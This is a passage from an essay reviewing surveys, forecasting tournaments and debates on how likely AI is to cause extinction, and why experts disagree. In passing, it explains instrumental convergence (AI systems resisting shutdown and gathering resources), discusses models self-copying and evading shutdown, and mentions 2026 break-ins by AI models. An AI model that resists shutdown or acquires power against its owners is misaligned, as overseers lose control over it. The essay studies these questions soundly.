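Yet most of the panel is hopeful. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. However, while 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

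Whether 2% or 10% is more relevant depends on how fast AI improves, which the panel may be underestimating. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. That is a reason to take the rapid scenario seriously, although matching the best humans at physical work by 2030 would be a much bigger step.

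The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Its paper *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as at least 10 million deaths. The median answer was therefore probably below 5%. A third expected AI to be beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. But they worried most about what people would do with AI, and 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security.

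This group may over-represent people who are worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported and partnered on the survey. In addition, 93% of the respondents had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

### People who study the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had 272 participants from 37 countries and three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on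 AI governance and risk. They included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk specialists in financial services, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The team listed 24 risks. The experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities (such as skill at deception or weapons design) would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they are. The average for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, and for 18 of the 24 risks it was at least 10%. If companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective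 efforts", the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

These numbers are far higher than LEAP's, mostly because the threshold for a catastrophe is much lower. A cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each participant rated only the risks in their own speciality, which may be the ones that worry them most.

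When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the concentration of power, and 22.1% disinformation and influence campaigns. They therefore don't divide neatly into those who fear losing control of AI and those who fear tech monopolies. For nearly every risk, they held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with it. That view fits poorly with the claim that these experts are a front for OpenAI and its rivals, although it doesn't endorse any particular rule. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design.

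The highest estimates come from people who lead the safety movement. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Attendees differed over what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that a future in which humans had lost power might not be bad.

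People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to build a career on it or be invited to the summit. The 25% is therefore good evidence of what safety leaders believe, but poor evidence of the size of the risk. Perhaps more surprisingly, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, such as by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On balance, they slightly favoured spending less on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves. Concentrated power is also one of the main complaints of critics who focus on AI's present harms.

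### AI researchers at large

Most AI researchers don't work on safety. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them repeatedly since 2016. Its latest published results are from October 2023, which is old for such a fast-moving field. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and offered each person $50. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

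Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. The broadest was how likely AI was to one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, as in 2022, and it was also 5% when the question had a limit of 100 years. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so consistent answers would not have been higher for this narrower question. The wording evidently affected the answers, so it would be unwise to make much of the difference between 5% and 10%.

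AI has progressed faster than researchers forecast. In 2023 they expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem. Less than three years later, OpenAI's unreleased model was making advances on such problems. Researchers who saw dangerous AI as a distant concern may have changed their minds since, but this survey series has no newer results to show it. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, Grace described the results of a 2024 survey as "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published.

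University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

One survey received 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of them. The most common worry was deliberate misuse by criminals and others (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A broader count of worries about advanced AI, adding alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%),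 would come to at most 12%, because some answers fell into more than one category.

In the survey, 3.4% of researchers named extinction as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that most researchers worry more about something else. But only 4.5% named bias, 4.0% privacy and 3.9% the concentration of power. If 3.4% is a reason to pay less attention to extinction, these figures are nearly as good a reason to pay less attention to the harms that Gebru and her colleagues campaign about. Each researcher gave one answer, and the answers were spread over around 50 categories, so almost every worry was bound to get a small share.

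### How 3%, 5%, 10% and 25% fit together

| Result | Who answered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | AI researchers, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Share of people whose main worry is existential risk |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline |
| 2% or 10% | LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median probability that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow or rapid |
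| 25% | Safety leaders, 2026 | Median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| 21.5% | AI risk specialists, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Mean probability of over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar by 2030, from one of 24 risks |

UCL's 3.4% is a share of people, while the other figures are probabilities. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about AI-enabled fraud, which is already happening to people they know. That researcher's answers would raise the AI Impacts figure but not UCL's.

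LEAP's median forecast is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. An expert who agrees with both forecasts, thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress and otherwise expects slow progress would have an overall estimate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, close to the AI Impacts median. If the chance of rapid progress were one in two, the estimate would be 6%.

The surveys' definitions of disaster also differ, and each may cover outcomes that the other leaves out. Permanent disempowerment might not kill anyone, so it could count in the AI Impacts survey but not in LEAP's. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would count in LEAP's survey but might not count in the AI Impacts survey, because humanity would survive and might well recover.

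Survey results also depend on the type of average used. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the broadest extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Saeri and colleagues report means, which may make their panel look more alarmed than medians would.

The gap between 5% and 25% reflects a real disagreement between AI researchers and safety leaders. The two groups answered almost the same question, and adding a 100-year limit made no difference to the researchers' median. Forecasting studies have examined why they disagree.

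### Hope and fear in the same people

The AI Impacts survey also asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48.4% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

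Other surveys show the same mixture. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists by their views of the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, thought both were high. Only 20.6% were simply positive, and 9.5% were sceptical. Members of the public were about half as likely as the scientists to see both high risks and high benefits.

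Researchers' opinions on policy also don't fully match Andreessen's or Yudkowsky's. When asked in 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34.7% chose a slower pace, 38.4% a faster one and 26.9% the current one. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, yet 54.7% thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

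Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents to the UCL survey saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought they were roughly equal and only 9% saw more risks. Those figures suggest that the profession would be receptive to Andreessen's optimism, but two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or image. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, and LeCun would agree. Most also thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, as Gebru would. Since a majority held each of these last two views, some researchers must hold both.

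The division into camps therefore describes public spokespeople much better than it describes the profession. People with strong and consistent opinions have more reason to write manifestos and sign open letters. A researcher who expects AI to be wonderful, gives it a 5% chance of ending in disaster and isn't sure what to do about that has a view that is harder to sum up in a headline.

### The dispute over method

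The 5% figure made news around the world in January 2024, and other researchers soon criticized the survey behind it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their objections to the survey's funding, the framing of its questions and who answered them.

AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 survey, and from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money, about $100,000, went to respondents so that people without strong views would bother to answer. Grace thinks it would be weird to spend that much removing one bias and then introduce another for the funders' sake.

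That is a good answer to the suspicion that the results were rigged. But a funder can influence the survey evidence without dishonesty by choosing which surveys to pay for, and funders who fear extinction will tend to pay for questions about it. The UCL team had its own leanings. Its paper criticises the AI safety field for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and its question let each person name only their main worry, which makes it hard for a danger that people think unlikely to be chosen.

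Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, and said that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. The question with five outcomes did make that assumption, but the three extinction questions didn't, and their medians were just as high. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey's extinction questions didn't specify how extinction would come about.

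Grace concedes part of van Erven's point. It is unclear which terrible outcomes the respondents had in mind, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability they gave. The common summary that "AI researchers see a 5% risk of extinction" therefore goes beyond the data.

More basically, people who answer 5% may not mean anything precise by it. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike. Grace replies that nobody else has yet reproduced this effect, and that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second reply seems fair, but it assumes that the person had a belief about the risk before taking the survey.

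Margaret Mitchell, who had also received an invitation, pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply than busy senior ones. Grace defends the 15% response rate as respectable for a survey of this size and much better than UCL's 4%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who feared extinction had no special reason to accept. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that most groups responded at similar rates.

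An influx of activists can't explain the survey's result. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

But this defence raises doubts about what the answers mean. If people who can't remember ever thinking about a question give the same answer as everybody else, the answer may mean little more than "unlikely, but who knows". The people who had thought about it a lot gave a higher median, 9%. That might be because thinking about it reveals the danger, or because worried people think about it more. The preprint is also inconsistent here. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to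 an extremely bad outcome, which would put their median above 10%, but another table lists the same group's median as 5%.

O'Donovan and colleagues reject asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but says that governments have to act on some guess about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology. The survey is good enough to refute the once-common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, but a legislator can't use it to determine whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%.

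### Whether worry depends on the employer

If talk of extinction were mainly a way to advertise AI, company employees might be expected to report more concern about extinction than academics do. They should report less if commercial interest mainly makes people play down the dangers of their own product.

Surveys have found little difference between industry and academic researchers in how they view AI's risks. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups. When asked about five possible outcomes, industry respondents gave slightly more probability to good ones (a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, against 10% among academics), but the medians for bad outcomes were identical. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in the UCL data, about the same share of each group named existential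 risk as their main worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff in LEAP's early waves, which were mostly about how fast AI would advance and spread.

Where researchers work does seem to affect their views on some other subjects. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Hardly anyone in a firm named environmental damage, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. These differences are small, but they look more like researchers defending their industry than promoting fear of its products.

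The comparison between academia and industry has weaknesses. "Industry" covers both a carmaker's vision team and OpenAI's staff, but of those two companies, only OpenAI has leaders who issue the warnings. Five per cent is also a round number that many people choose, so equal medians could hide real differences. And if Gebru and her colleagues are right that academics depend heavily on Silicon Valley's money, universities are not a clean comparison group. Still, academics with no AI model to sell give the same median odds of disaster as people in industry, so it is hard to believe that the fear is only a product of marketing. Companies could still use the fear to their advantage, even if they did not create it.

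The gap between researchers in general and safety leaders is much larger, and the leaders' jobs depend on people taking the danger seriously. Their incomes may have influenced their estimates, but it is at least as likely that their estimates led them to the jobs. A single survey, taken years after they chose a career, can't show which came first.

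## Why experts disagree: forecasting studies and debates

In surveys, safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 25%, compared with about 5% among AI researchers in general. The surveys can't explain this gap. Some people may have financial reasons for their beliefs. People may also disagree because they expect different things of the next few years, distrust each other's kind of evidence, or don't know the other side's arguments. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by testing what people know, paying them to persuade each other, and having opponents argue for two months.

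### Whether sceptics know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from safety research and whether they agreed with nine statements, drawn mostly from objections experts had raised in earlier interviews.

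The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The sample was less divided than these labels suggest. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

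One idea Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead a capable agent to the same intermediate goals. A system can't cure a disease or run a company if someone turns it off, and it can usually do either better with more money and computing power. It would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if nobody had programmed it to. Safety advocates use this argument to answer the objection that AI will be harmless as long as nobody gives it hostile aims.

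Only 21% of the respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, but 37% knew at least a little about it. Of those who knew it best, 29% thought that future AI systems will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

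The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Opinion could also affect knowledge, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The sample also included safety researchers, who learn these terms at work. Field recruited most of them through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

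A small experiment within the survey tested the explanation more directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and the reading took five minutes, so longer study of the field could still have an effect.

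### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP surveys, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for distant questions the institute rewarded people who best predicted the other participants' forecasts.

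Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. The last two rows cover only participants who answered a follow-up survey. The third row gives their forecasts from the tournament, and the fourth gives their answers when the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much as this would.

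| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive (tournament forecasts of those who answered the follow-up survey) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 1% | 6% |

Among follow-up survey respondents, the experts' tournament forecast of extinction risk was about nine times as high as the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was still six times as high, so different expectations about when AI will become powerful explain only part of the disagreement. The superforecasters doubted that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone or could reach the millions of people in remote places.

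They took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they wouldn't face the embarrassment of a wrong forecast for decades. They support this with the finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

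The format may also have been at fault. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex questions. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 3% estimate is not a neutral measure of what AI specialists believe.

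### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results: scores on three standard tests and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

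The experts deserve some credit for this, but the four results came from the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Experts did worse than superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they follow, and in AI they happened to be right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming nothing would change.

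The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of risk by 2100.

Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk should still rise to the extent that they depended on powerful AI being far away. The follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised their estimate from about 0.2% to 1% by 2100, and to 3% by 2200. If AGI arrives well before 2070, there will be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong, so 1% may be too low. But superforecasters also doubted that an AI would have dangerous goals or be able to kill everyone, and success at a mathematics contest has little bearing on those doubts.

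### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what they disagree about and what would change their minds, to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. After the institute published the tournament's results that July, some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for concern, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The collaboration also helps test both suspicions.

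For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the team expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

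Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

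By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. These sceptics are therefore unlikely to have been unconcerned because they had never heard the case for concern, although that may be true of some researchers in Field's survey.

The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

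An example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* helps explain why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some alarming event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate might rise to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, fall to 0.4%. Even after the event, the estimate would be far below 20%. The paper adds that if one question could remove most of a disagreement this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

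Different evidence would also change the two groups' minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy or from most advances in its abilities. By that standard, the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should interest a sceptic more than any mathematical proof by AI, although breaking into a computer falls far short of continuing to run on it against its owner's wishes.

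### Different starting points

The disagreement was narrower over longer periods. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, such as by halving the population or making life miserable, and concerned participants gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

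Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to worldviews that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to harm the one it overtakes. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

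On the forum where the institute published its summary, one reader objected that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on long arguments, because no precedent exists. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince superforecasters, who are chosen for their good judgement, is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The reply has some force, but it is weakened by the fact that superforecasters later did worse than experts at predicting AI progress.

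The project had only 22 participants, so its results could reflect the particular people who took part. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a similar conclusion from much more material. They used several AI models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Of the basic disagreements they identified, 40.1% were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and only 11.1% about values.

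LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI systems much as filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks a safety failure that could cause extinction allows no second chance, and he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Evidence could in principle settle some of this dispute, because they disagree about what will happen rather than how much human survival matters.

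Koçak and colleagues studied public statements and make no claim about the motives behind them. A company head who exaggerated the danger to attract investors would also talk about causes and forecasts, so the study's results can't rule out commercial motives.

### Newcomers are easier to move

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After he had spoken for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him, and then they took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members before and after the event.

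They had asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

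People who go to a talk with that title are not a representative sample. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already about ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The study had no comparison group, Soares was one of its authors, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The difference between newcomers and experts is still informative because it fits the results of the adversarial collaboration. A good talk can persuade people who are new to the arguments, but those who already know them have mostly made up their minds. Before the event, the well-informed members of the audience were no more worried than the others, which is a further reason to doubt that ignorance explains much of the disagreement.

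### Changes of mind in 2026

Events have been more persuasive than debates, at least about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. Much of the recent evidence concerns Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on METR's findings when it estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027.

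Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are now revising their views too quickly. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with that position. METR's report is about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think the obstacles lie elsewhere, such as in collecting data from other fields, and the report has no evidence about those. This seems logically right, though anyone whose doubts were about automating AI research does have a reason to change their mind.

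In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares various people's forecasts with the next 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders expected within six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype, but his own forecasts were also too slow.

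On the speed of progress, company leaders with billions of dollars at stake were closer to the truth than forecasters with nothing to sell, which counts against the claim that the leaders' statements are mere publicity. They may still be wrong about extinction, a separate prediction that nobody can score yet.

These changes of mind are also about timelines. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants almost agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but still differed more than a hundredfold on the chance of catastrophe. Someone could therefore move their forecast for superintelligence from 2040 to 2028 without becoming a safety advocate. But they would probably worry at least a little about having less time, since both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel thought fast progress was riskier than slow progress.

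### Whether interest explains the disagreement

The surveys found academics about as worried as people in industry, and the forecasting studies are also evidence against commercial interest as the main source of the fear. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers recruited the concerned group as safety and generalist researchers, not as company representatives, and the group still put the risk at 20% after two months of criticism. Commercial interest does not explain the sceptics' views either, since superforecasters have no obvious reason to protect the AI industry. Field found that industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with average scores of 3.57 and 3.27 out of 5. The industry group was too small to support a firm conclusion, but if fear were a sales technique, one would expect industry respondents to agree less than academics.

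These results show that the disagreement would exist even without warnings from Altman or Amodei. They concern researchers and forecasters, so they aren't evidence of why the two men issue those warnings.

Interests other than money from AI companies are harder to rule out. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. One commenter on the results pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. That may understate what superforecasters have to lose, because their reputations depend on not getting carried away.

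For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence if trusted colleagues changed their minds. But people who just wanted to agree with their friends would have given the same answer.

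## Studies of the communities, their money and their careers

In the forecasting studies, seeing their peers change their minds was one of the things most likely to change people's views on AI risk. So it matters who those peers are, where they get their ideas and who pays them. Critics think the answers discredit the safety movement, but the same questions apply to the optimists.

### Inside the safety community

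*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treats the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the group's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the 2024 study as an ethnography, a study based on observing what a group does.

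Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their account with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads the book *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. By then, the same circle of people has influenced the student's moral aims, choice of job and beliefs about AI.

This explains how a belief spreads, but not whether it is true. Medical students also get their ideals, job advice and evidence from one profession. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so the study has no comparison group and can't show whether close friendships and private jargon are specific to AI safety or common in small fields. Ahmed is also not a neutral observer. According to the notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed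 thinks the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China.

One event in the paper is relevant to the dependence claim. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to the movement through a fund linked to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, yet Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". Its members evidently hadn't been faking their beliefs for his sake, though other donors remained.

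Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how hard the AI safety community can be for outsiders to join or check. Many researchers post their findings on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. They tended to answer that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for them, or were too busy.

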